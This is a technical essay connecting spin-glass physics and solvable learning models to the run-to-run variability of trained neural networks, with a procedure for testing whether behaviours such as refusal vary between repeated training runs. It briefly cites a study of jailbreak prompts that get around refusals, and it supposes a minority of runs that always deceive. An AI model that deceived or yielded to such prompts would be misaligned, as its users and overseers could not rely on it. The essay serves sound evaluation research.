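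In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, every pair of spins has a random interaction that favors either alignment or opposition. Newman and Stein describe Giorgio Parisi's solution of the model in *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*. At low temperature, the Gibbs distribution divides into many states that no simple symmetry relates, and only a few of them have appreciable weight. Free energy and magnetization are still self-averaging, so measuring them would not reveal that two specimens have different sets of states.

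Differences between specimens can show up in the overlap distribution, a histogram of the overlaps between many pairs of configurations drawn independently from the same specimen. For an ordinary magnet without a field, the histogram has the same two spikes in every specimen, one for pairs that point the same way and one for pairs that point in opposite ways. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model it has several spikes, and most of their positions and heights change from specimen to specimen, however large N is. Only the two outermost spikes appear at the same positions in almost every specimen.

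The heights change because the free energies of the leading states differ by only about the temperature T, although each is proportional to N. Suppose that in one specimen the second and third states have free energies 0.7T and 1.6T above the lowest. The three weights are then 59%, 29% and 12%, and two draws land in the same state 45% of the time. If the gaps in another specimen are 2.5T and 3T, the weights are 88%, 7% and 4%, and two draws land in the same state 79% of the time. These gaps are far too small to measure per spin when N is large.

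In a spin glass, the choice between solutions can stay random without symmetry or coincidence. Two unrelated solutions are rarely equally good, but a spin glass has so many states that a few are nearly always close to the best.

Physicists disagree about how widely this picture applies. Newman and Stein conclude that it cannot describe spin glasses in any finite number of dimensions if only nearby spins interact. One alternative they discuss has only two states, which differ by flipping every spin. Chatterjee mentions the counterargument that their reasoning about infinite systems may not represent large finite ones. The dispute matters less for neural networks because their long-range interactions resemble those of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

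### Rules that the student cannot reproduce

Training examples can be frustrated too. If no student can reproduce the teacher's rule, fitting one example may mean getting another wrong, and different students can get different examples wrong. This is where spin-glass phases can appear in learning. Seung and colleagues also found that the generalization error here doesn't always rise with temperature, so noisier training can sometimes improve generalization.

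In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre studied students with fewer units than their teacher. The missing units have the same effect as Gaussian noise in the training data. Sporre's calculation allows for one step of replica symmetry breaking, in which two students trained on the same data can have either of two overlaps. At low noise the perceptron undergoes a phase transition, but not to optimal learning.

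A spin-glass phase need not make the error rate unpredictable. Calculations for such phases commonly assume that all students have the same overlap R with the teacher and that only their overlaps with each other vary. Suppose R = 0.9, so that every student is wrong on 14.4% of inputs. Two students with an overlap of 0.95 disagree on 10.1% of inputs, and two with an overlap of 0.85 disagree on 17.7%. How often each overlap occurs could depend on the training set at any size. The error rate would then be self-averaging, but the rate at which two runs on the same data disagree would not be.

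Large networks trained on human text also have to compromise between conflicting examples, but that alone doesn't put them in a spin-glass phase. The calculations are for small architectures with random inputs, and in Sporre's calculation each weight can take only two values.

### Runs that get trapped

A run can also end in a bad solution that has less weight than the good one, because it gets stuck there. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for perceptrons with discrete weights and an intermediate number of examples, perfect generalization coexists with a metastable spin-glass state. A metastable state is not the most probable one, but a barrier keeps the system from leaving it. If the barrier's height is bN in units of the temperature, the time to cross it grows as e^(bN). With b = 0.01, escape is about 22,000 times slower at N = 1,000 and 10^43 times slower at N = 10,000 than it would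 be without the barrier.

When two states coexist, runs differ only if something that doesn't average out, such as the signs of a few weights or the branch taken at a plateau, traps some of them and not others. If almost every random start lies on the side of the barrier where runs get stuck, almost every large run fails, and the failure is self-averaging. Approximate message passing fails in this way on the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1.

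If a fraction p of runs gets trapped, a score that is 1 for trapped runs and 0 for the rest has variance p(1 − p) at any size. In the two-cluster task of Ben Arous and colleagues, half of the runs end up misclassifying half the data and the rest make almost no errors, so the error rate has a mean of about 25% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Trapped runs drift among equally bad solutions. They never escape if the clusters have no spread, and if the clusters are tight, escaping takes far longer than getting trapped.

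In the four-cluster task, the variance follows from the success rate at each width:

| Hidden neurons | Successful runs | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 0.085 |
| 8 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 16 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 32 | 99.96% | 0.0004 |

More inputs would not change these figures. Adding hidden neurons at first makes the outcome less predictable, because the chance of success rises from near zero to closer to even. Adding more then makes success nearly certain. Researchers who study only small networks could therefore conclude that a behavior becomes less stable with size, just before the trend reverses. Traps of this kind produce a distribution of scores across runs with two peaks, a pattern that also occurs in some real networks.

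### Gradient descent does not sample a Gibbs distribution

Ordinary gradient descent follows a path from its starting point and usually stops at a solution near that path, so it does not produce the Gibbs distribution that Seung and colleagues assume. Alloys do not always reach a Gibbs distribution either. *Spin Glasses* describes experiments in which an alloy cooled in a magnetic field responded more strongly to that field than the same alloy did when the field was applied only after cooling.

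We therefore can't infer how often gradient descent will find a class of solutions from the volume of that class. In the two-cluster task, the successful solutions have a lower loss than the traps, so at low temperature and with plenty of data, a Gibbs distribution would almost never produce a trapped network. Yet half of the gradient descent runs get trapped. Conversely, a linear student with more weights than examples has infinitely many solutions, and a Gibbs distribution would spread over them, but gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches the same one every time.

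The conclusions from symmetry still hold. If neither the initialization nor the update rule distinguishes between hidden neurons, every arrangement of them is equally likely after any amount of training. The variance is still p(1 − p), because it doesn't depend on why a fraction p of runs ends one way. It can still be divided into a part between training sets and a part between runs on the same training set.

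Size still affects the choice, but more weakly. Suppose a run takes branch A when the average of N independent contributions is positive, and each contribution has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so the run takes branch A with probability Φ(0.01√N). That is 54% at N = 100, 84% at N = 10,000 and practically 100% at N = 1,000,000. A Gibbs learner with log-odds of 0.01N would choose A in 99% of runs at N of about 460, while the learner that follows the average needs an N of about 54,000.

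If the contributions have a mean of zero, the branch stays random at any size. Two runs on the same data always take the same branch if the randomness comes entirely from the data, and do so half the time if it comes entirely from the seed. If each source supplies half of the variance, they take the same branch two thirds of the time.

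## How to test a disposition for self-averaging with repeated training runs

Repeated training runs can show whether a real disposition averages out, which the solvable models cannot. The test is the one Wiseman and Domany applied to magnets, with a complete training run in place of each magnet. For one magnet model, they simulated between 436 and 2,000 magnets at each size.

### The procedure

1. Choose a behavior, a rule for recognizing it in an answer, and a fixed set of prompts.
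2. Choose one training recipe and at least three model sizes. Two are not enough, because the variance can rise before it falls, as it did in the four-cluster task.
3. Train several runs at each size, varying everything that would change if a developer started again.
4. Sample several answers to every prompt from every run, and calculate each run's behavior rate and response profile.
5. Estimate the variance between runs at each size, subtract the measurement noise, and see whether the rest falls as the models grow.

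The choice of prompts should not depend on the answers of the runs under test. If an experimenter picks the prompts on which one run misbehaved most, part of that run's high misbehavior score is luck, and the other runs will look better by comparison. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When they needed a model's most effective prompts, they used half of its answers to select the prompts and the other half to score the model. They also fixed their predictions and their rules for interpreting the results before each experiment.

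### A variance for behavior rates

For a rare behavior, the relative variance R of the behavior and that of its absence can even move in opposite directions as models grow. Suppose small models comply with dangerous requests 10% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and large models 1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 point. R for compliance rises elevenfold, from 0.09 to 1. R for refusal falls elevenfold. A better measure is the normalized variance

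V = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p is a run's behavior rate and p̄ is the mean over runs. V is the same for compliance and refusal, and in this example it stays at 0.01.

The denominator is the largest variance that a rate with mean p̄ can have. V is therefore 0 when all runs have the same rate and 1 when each run either always or never shows the behavior. V is also the correlation between one run's answers to two independently drawn prompts. All the cases below have a mean rate of 5%.

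| Rates of the runs | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 4%, half at 6% | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Half at 0%, half at 10% | 1 | 0.05 |
| One in twenty at 100%, the rest at 0% | 19 | 1 |

If the mean rate approaches a value between 0 and 1 as models grow, V goes to zero if and only if R does. If the mean goes to zero, V can vanish while runs still differ by large factors. Such differences may matter for a dangerous behavior, so both V and R are worth reporting.

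The test for the response profile divides the sum of the per-prompt variances by the sum of the per-prompt denominators. If each run always complies with its own random fifth of 1,000 prompts, V is only 0.001 for the compliance rate but 1 for the profile.

### Removing measurement noise

Finite sampling makes runs look more different than they are. With s answers to each of m prompts, it adds a variance of

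(1/m²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/s

to the measured rate. To estimate this term, insert the observed proportions for p_i and replace s by s − 1, because observed proportions make p_i(1 − p_i) slightly too small on average. Then subtract the result from the observed variance between runs.

For 400 prompts with one answer each and a probability of 20% on every prompt, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, subtracting the noise variance from the measured variance leaves a standard deviation of about 5.0. If the measured standard deviation is 2.1 points, only 0.6 remains, and the true value could easily be zero. The difference in variances is sometimes negative. An experimenter who averages it over many behaviors should keep the negative values, since rounding them up to zero would bias the average.

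The correction for sampling noise must use each prompt's own probability of compliance. A run that always complies with 80 of the 400 prompts and never with the rest has an overall rate of 20% but no sampling noise, so a correction based on the overall rate would subtract too much. Estimating the probabilities for individual prompts requires at least two answers per prompt.

Noise also lowers the correlation between two runs' response profiles. Chang and colleagues, who sampled 20 answers per prompt, used a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

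corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b),

where r is the observed correlation and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To find a reliability, they correlated the profile from a model's odd-numbered answers with the one from its even-numbered answers. Suppose this gives 0.80 for both models. Each half contains only ten answers per prompt, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2 × 0.80/(1 + 0.80), converts it to 0.89 for all 20. Two models with identical true profiles would then show a correlation of about 0.89. If the observed correlation is 0.72, the corrected one is 0.72/0.89 = 0.81.

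For single yes-or-no answers, a common alternative is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two runs that each comply with 20% of prompts would agree on 68% of prompts by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, kappa is 0.5. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to compare the answers of language models that differed only in their seeds.

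None of these corrections removes errors in the measuring instrument. Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal, and an audit of its labels lowered the estimated mean rate of non-refusal from 53% to 28%. If a judge makes the same mistake on similar answers from two models, the models also look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written them. Unreliable tests can instead make models look less alike than they are. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that their measures of gender bias varied so much because the tests were unreliable, with few or badly written items.

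### Counting runs instead of answers

Answers from the same run are not independent evidence about the recipe. Suppose five runs give 200 answers each, and 20% of the 1,000 answers show the behavior. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct standard error for the recipe's mean is 2.6 points, and more answers from the same five runs cannot bring it below 2.2.

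A permutation test on run averages avoids this mistake. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compares how misaligned models became under two training methods, with four runs of one and five of the other. The error bars in its main chart come from evaluation samples pooled across runs, but the paper also tests the run averages. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. All four runs of one method scored higher than all five of the other, so no other division gives as large a difference, and p = 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs per method there are only 20 divisions, so p cannot fall below 0.05.

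### Separating the sources of variation

Each source of variation calls for a different comparison.

| Source | What the runs share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Data sample | The rules for collecting data | The documents, with several seeds for each set |
| Initialization | Data sample and data order | The starting weights |
| Data order | Data sample and starting weights | The sequence of examples |
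| Post-training | The pretrained model | The seed of the later training |
| Hardware noise | All data and all seeds | Nothing that the experimenter controls |

Post-training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Chang and colleagues studied it with a nested design, in which they post-trained each pretrained model more than once. They took 75 language models with a billion parameters each from DataDecide, a public suite with three pretraining runs for each of 25 collections of text. They then gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, which made 150 models.

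A nested design, in which each pretrained model is post-trained with several seeds, can separate the variance due to pretraining from the variance due to post-training. Suppose each model is post-trained with two seeds, and rates have a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds of the same model. If the models' average rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance of those averages is 25. Post-training contributes 4²/2 = 8 of this, which leaves 17 for pretraining, a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

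In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model gave an estimate of the mean rate for its collection of text with a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretrained models, each with one post-training seed, reduced the error to 1.99 points. Three post-training seeds on a single pretrained model would reduce it less, because all three runs would share whatever is unusual about that model.

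A crossed design can test whether the contributions of different sources of randomness are additive, which they were not in image classifiers. For example, one could train 16 models, one for each combination of four initializations and four data orders. If the initialization has an effect of its own, the four runs that share one will resemble each other. If any small disturbance changes a run's result unpredictably, those four will be no more alike than runs with different initializations.

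Chang and colleagues trained two runs of this kind. One used the initialization of one DataDecide model and the data order of another, and the second did the reverse. They also repeated one of the original runs twice with the same seed. The two repeats differ from each other only because of hardware noise, but they differ from the original in equipment and software as well. The intervals for these comparisons cover how much the results would change with other prompts, but not with other pretrained models.

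Changing the seed usually leaves the training data the same, so it would not reveal whether the particular training set determines which disposition the model learns, as the fields determine the direction of magnetization in the random-field magnet. To test for this, an experimenter would need to divide the available documents into separate training sets and train at least two models with different seeds on each.

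### How many runs are enough

If the runs' rates are normally distributed, then (n − 1) times the variance estimated from n runs, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimated one.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
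| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

Three training runs can show that results vary, but little more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then calculated how many runs a comparison of two recipes needs. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level nine times out of ten, each recipe needs about

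n = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4 this gives about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for 3.2 points. But σ itself comes from three runs, and its interval extends from 2.3 to 28 points. For the larger difference, the required number could therefore be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

Testing for self-averaging means comparing variances, which takes more runs than comparing means. With ten runs at each of two model sizes, the standard F test at the 5% level detects a tenfold fall in variance about nine times out of ten. It detects a halving only about one time in six, and would need about 90 runs at each size to detect one nine times out of ten. Under strong self-averaging, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the variance tenfold. If the variance falls only as 1/√size, the same increase reduces it about threefold, which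 a test with ten runs per size would miss more often than not.

Runs at several sizes give a better estimate of how variance changes with size. The suite of van der Wal and colleagues has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If log variance is linear in log size, the slope estimate from such a design has a standard error of about 0.19. That is enough to distinguish a slope of −1 (strong self-averaging) from 0 (none), but not to distinguish −1 reliably from −0.5.

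A small minority of runs that behave differently is harder to detect. If one run in twenty always deceives and the others never do, ten runs have a 60% chance of containing no deceiver, and the estimated variance is then zero. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one deceiver. The intervals above do not apply to such a distribution.

### What the runs cost

Each of the 75 DataDecide runs processed 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each run in the suite of van der Wal and colleagues processed about 300 billion. The largest set of repeated runs they describe is from Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initialization. According to Chang and colleagues, each of these ten runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data center processor, so all ten would take about 17 years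 on a single A100.

Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Ten runs with 70 billion parameters would need ten times as much computation as ten runs with 7 billion on the same amount of text, and a hundred times as much if the text grew in proportion to the model.

The runs at the largest size use most of the compute, so adding runs at small sizes improves the test with little extra compute. With 30 small runs and 10 large ones, the chance of detecting a tenfold fall in variance rises from about 90% to 98%. Repeating only the post-training takes even less compute, but it can't reveal variation from pretraining.

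### What each outcome would mean

| Result | Interpretation | Consequence for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| V falls as 1/size | The disposition is strongly self-averaging | One large run represents the recipe |
| V levels off above zero | It is not self-averaging; a few directions or a shared cause may control it | Larger models need as many repeated runs as small ones |
| The rates form two peaks | Runs take one of two branches | The mean describes no actual model; report the share of runs in each group |
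| The rate is stable but the profile is not | Only the rate is self-averaging | One run shows how often the behavior occurs, but not on which prompts |
| V changes at one size only | A new ability, a few failed runs or a change in the recipe may be responsible | Repeat that size and add sizes on either side |

V alone is not enough to tell whether the runs' rates form two peaks. If half the runs have a rate of 25% and the other half 75%, V is 0.25, but it can also be 0.25 when the rates form a single broad hump centered at 50%. It is therefore best to plot the rate of every run.

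A few failed runs can also distort the variance measured at one model size. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers in accuracy among their 50 runs. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in training loss. Including them in a comparison of variances could make larger models look less stable in general.

### Size changes more than the variance

A larger model also understands more. A small model may fail to refuse a request because it does not understand it, or may produce repetitive text that a judge counts as compliance. Chang and colleagues excluded such incoherent answers. Formatting can also affect scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, so its lower score may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions.

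Training time also matters. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's image classifiers, wider networks varied more at the same point in training but less at the same accuracy, so it makes sense to compare sizes both ways. The theory also keeps the ratio of examples to parameters fixed. But van der Wal and colleagues trained every model in their suite on the same amount of text, about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 730 for the largest, so any trend with size could partly reflect the changing ratio.

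Small differences between runs look larger on prompts near a threshold. Suppose the runs' log-odds of complying with a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average model complies half the time, the compliance rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and V is about 0.06. If the average model complies 2% of the time, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and V is about 0.005. A larger model that was only more cautious would therefore seem far more stable, even though its runs differed just as much in log-odds. Reporting the spread in log-odds as well would show when this had happened.

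The effect can be large. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's logic questions, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that a model labeled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other kinds of statement. They attribute the drop to a shift toward answering "unknown", not to a loss of ability. They always took the model's most probable answer, which sharpens such thresholds because probabilities of 49% and 51% then lead to opposite answers every time.

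Wiseman and Domany dealt with a similar problem by measuring each magnet at its own transition temperature. For a language model, one could write a series of increasingly insistent requests and find the point at which the model from each run complies half the time. One could then compare how much these points vary between runs at different model sizes, regardless of the average level of caution.

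### Can the weights of one network replace repeated runs?

*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) proposes a theory that would allow a failure of self-averaging to be detected in a single network. The theory uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where W is the N × M weight matrix of one layer. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer responds to inputs along M perpendicular directions. In many well-trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues λ falls roughly as λ^(−a), and the best layers tend to have a near 2.

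Martin and Hinrichs argue that self-averaging makes a network's weights typical, so that the network also works on new data. Atypical weights should produce either an exponent below 2 or a "correlation trap". To look for traps, one shuffles all the entries of the matrix, which destroys the learned arrangement. A trap is an eigenvalue well above the range that random matrix theory predicts for the shuffled matrix. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) defines self-averaging by the relative variance between independent samples, as physicists do, but offers the shuffling procedure as a direct test on one matrix.

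The boundary at 2 has a statistical basis. If M eigenvalues were drawn independently from such a distribution, the largest would be of order M^(1/(a−1)). For a = 3 that is only √M, a negligible part of the sum. For a = 1.5 it is M², so one eigenvalue dominates the average, which then changes greatly from one set of draws to the next. But the variance of independent draws is infinite when a is 3 or less, so a test based on relative variance would put the boundary at 3. The eigenvalues of a trained matrix are also not independent.

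Experiments have linked these marks to poor performance. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on images of digits for ten million steps. Its test accuracy rose late, peaked at about a million steps and then collapsed, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Traps appeared as the collapse began and grew more numerous as it continued, and the average exponent fell below 2. A small model trained on modular addition also developed traps when it collapsed, but its exponent rose. Martin and Hinrichs themselves warn that not every trap means poor generalization.

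Weight spectra can also predict the quality of larger models. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived a score from the final layer's weights alone that tracked test accuracy across image and language models. With the best choice of its one adjustable constant, the score depends only on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, which measures how unequal the eigenvalues are.

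However, runs can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. A Hebb student with 0.05 examples per weight has a generalization error of 44%, but this error is self-averaging. Martin and Hinrichs also associate self-averaging with equal annealed and quenched averages, which is too strict. In the coin example, the logarithm of the product is strongly self-averaging, although the two averages differ by 0.085 per toss at any length.

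Networks with the same spectrum can have different dispositions. In the linear model with a cue and a proxy, reversing the sign of the component of every neuron's weights along the direction u turns a network that follows the cue into one that follows the proxy, but leaves every eigenvalue of WᵀW unchanged. Half the runs could therefore follow the cue and half the proxy, with no difference in their spectra.

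Spectra might still warn of some failures, and repeated runs could test this. One would train ten runs under each of several recipes, some that produce traps and some that don't, and compare V between the recipes. Martin's paper does not provide this evidence, because its illustration of how eigenvalues scale with matrix size is calculated rather than measured on trained networks of different widths. If recipes with traps consistently had a larger V for some behavior, a developer could use the spectrum as a warning for models too expensive to train twice.

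## How much performance varies between runs of real networks

Most published studies that repeat training use a single model size. They show how far one run can be from the average for its recipe, but testing self-averaging requires repeats at several sizes. In the few studies that do this, larger models tend to vary less from run to run than smaller ones in their loss and in the words they predict, but they vary more on some specific abilities.

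### Familiar and unfamiliar tests before 2025

Work before 2025 mostly found that runs of the same training recipe differ little on data like their training data and more on other data. The best of Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers scored 1.4 percentage points higher on the test set than the worst. To check whether the high scorers were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, more than four times that of true accuracy, so about 95% of the variance in test scores came from the limited size of the test set.

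Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on the larger photographs of ImageNet. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on photographs like those in the training set, but 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections of different pictures, including one of sketches and one called ObjectNet. The variance on sketches was more than 50 times that on photographs like the training set's. Runs that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, so the runs did not differ only in a general ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. Even a standard deviation of 0.26 points is small for most purposes.

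The contrast was sharper in language models. In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, with different seeds. The copies scored nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on a test of syntax. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later named this problem underspecification. Models that satisfy a training objective equally well can behave differently out of distribution, as Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) summarize it in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. The linear student that follows either a cue or a proxy is an extreme case.

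All these experiments used one model size, but Jordan also compared two sizes of BERT, fine-tuning each 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so the variance rose about a hundredfold with size. This probably reflects a fault in the training recipe. Other researchers had already found the larger model unstable and suggested increasing the learning rate gradually at the start and then training for longer at a lower rate. For Jordan's image classifiers, doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the true variance about fivefold.

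### How a tiny change alters a run

In another test, Jordan changed one randomly chosen weight by 0.1% and kept the seed the same. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images. Two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when training is this sensitive. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other noise removed. Changing a single weight sent the copies to different solutions if the change was made early in training, but not if it was made later. They counted two solutions as different if the training loss rose along the straight line between their weights.

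Wider and shallower networks were more stable in these tests. Pretrained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude, although further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The width result is a trend with size, but it concerns the weights, and two networks can have very different weights and still behave alike, as swapping hidden neurons shows.

Sensitivity also depends on the architecture, even when the task stays the same. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on each of several tasks and used a statistical model to sort the saved versions of each network into a few stages. All 40 image classifiers passed through the same stages in the same order. Networks that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113 followed several different routes, and some solved the task thousands of passes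 through the training data earlier than others. Removing two standard stabilizing features from the image classifiers made their routes vary too, and adding such features to networks whose routes had varied made them more consistent.

### Loss

A language model's loss on new text from the same source as its training data is the closest equivalent of the perceptron's generalization error. Most experiments vary only the seed, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens. The loss hardly differed between pools. With the best setting, the losses were 2.97713, 2.97733 and 2.97594, a standard deviation of 0.025% of the mean, and with other settings the standard deviation was at most about 0.1%.

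*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the effects of initialization and data order in a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Over five runs, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Each source alone produced more than three quarters of the full variance, so the two variances do not sum to the full variance, as in image classifiers. The two experiments differ in much more than model size, so comparing them would not reveal a trend with size.

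*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) does provide a trend. It trained small and large versions of BERT to fill in missing parts of written descriptions of molecules, five times at each size, varying both the initialization and the data sampling. The standard deviations below are calculated from its confidence intervals.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, mean | 0.651 | 0.178 |
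| Training loss, standard deviation | 0.0072 | 0.0005 |
| Training loss, relative variance | 0.00012 | 0.000007 |
| Validation loss, mean | 0.470 | 0.136 |
| Validation loss, standard deviation | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |
| Validation loss, relative variance | 0.00008 | 0.00004 |

The relative variance of the training loss fell about 17-fold, which is unlikely to be chance even with five runs per size. The variance of the validation loss, measured on examples outside the training set, fell 23-fold, but the mean loss fell too, so the relative variance only halved. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in four.

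Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared whole loss curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained models with 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, giving each size the amount of training that yields the lowest loss for the computation used. They subtracted the irreducible loss from every curve, which is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and however long the training. They then rescaled each curve so that its final loss and total training time were both 1.

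The rescaled curves of all sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, rescaled curves from different sizes differed less late in training than unscaled curves from different seeds at a single size. This is possible because dividing a curve by its own final value removes random variation that affects the whole later part of the run. *Abra* (2026) found the same agreement in models that generate images, after the first 15% of training.

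Vyas and colleagues' networks of different widths became less alike as training continued. Qiu and colleagues' loss curves for different model sizes coincide throughout training because model size and training time increase in the right proportion. But the curves could coincide even if the spread between seeds were the same at every size. To judge how closely the curves agree, Qiu and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation between seeds divided by the mean, after subtracting the irreducible loss. The square of this ratio is the relative variance R, so the way the ratio changes with size directly tests self-averaging.

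Subtracting the irreducible loss makes that test stricter. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, of which 2.7 is irreducible, and a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. The standard deviation is 0.1% of the total loss but 1% of the 0.3 that training can still improve. If a larger model reduced that 0.3 to 0.1 with the same standard deviation, the deviation would be 3% of the reducible loss but still about 0.1% of the total.

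### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can vary between runs even when the loss is stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialization changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, were relatively stable, and so was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

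Averaging over many tasks reduces the spread between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times. Its average score over a set of tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but its score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points. The paper tested whether training a model on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text helps. This raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, while its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the same technique in several languages and found that its benefit varied strongly between runs of both smaller and larger models. It had only three runs for each setup, too few to tell whether the benefit varied less in the larger models.

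Van der Wal and colleagues' suite allows a better test, with ten runs at each size. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, apart from the two outliers among the largest models. Using Hu and colleagues' method, they found that the outliers left the usual sequence of stages long before their scores dropped. This did not give a practical early warning, because predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

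To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on each task to have a standard deviation of 1 at every size, which removes any trend in the spread. They then averaged each run's scores over four tasks and reported the variance of those averages, which depends only on how strongly the task scores are correlated. It would be 1 if the scores were perfectly correlated and 0.25 if they were independent. It was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes and 0.98 at the largest, presumably because the outliers did badly on all four tasks. Reading these figures as the spread between runs would lead to the wrong conclusion that the largest models were the least stable.

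Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 steps, and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect early agreement was high because all the models gave the same wrong answers before they had learned much.

### Do larger models make the same predictions?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to compare whole predictions. After every piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If one run gives token s the probability p(s) and another gives it q(s), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

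Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)].

The divergence between two runs is zero if they make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the runs give the first token probabilities of 70% and 60%, the divergence is 0.022. If the probabilities are 70% and 65%, it is 0.006, about a quarter as much. For small differences, the divergence therefore behaves like a variance, scaling roughly with the square of the difference.

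Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use context, in different ways |
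| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | To use longer contexts |

During the third phase, every run got better at predicting text, but the runs grew less alike. In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models never became similar again, and they differed about as much at the end of training as at the start.

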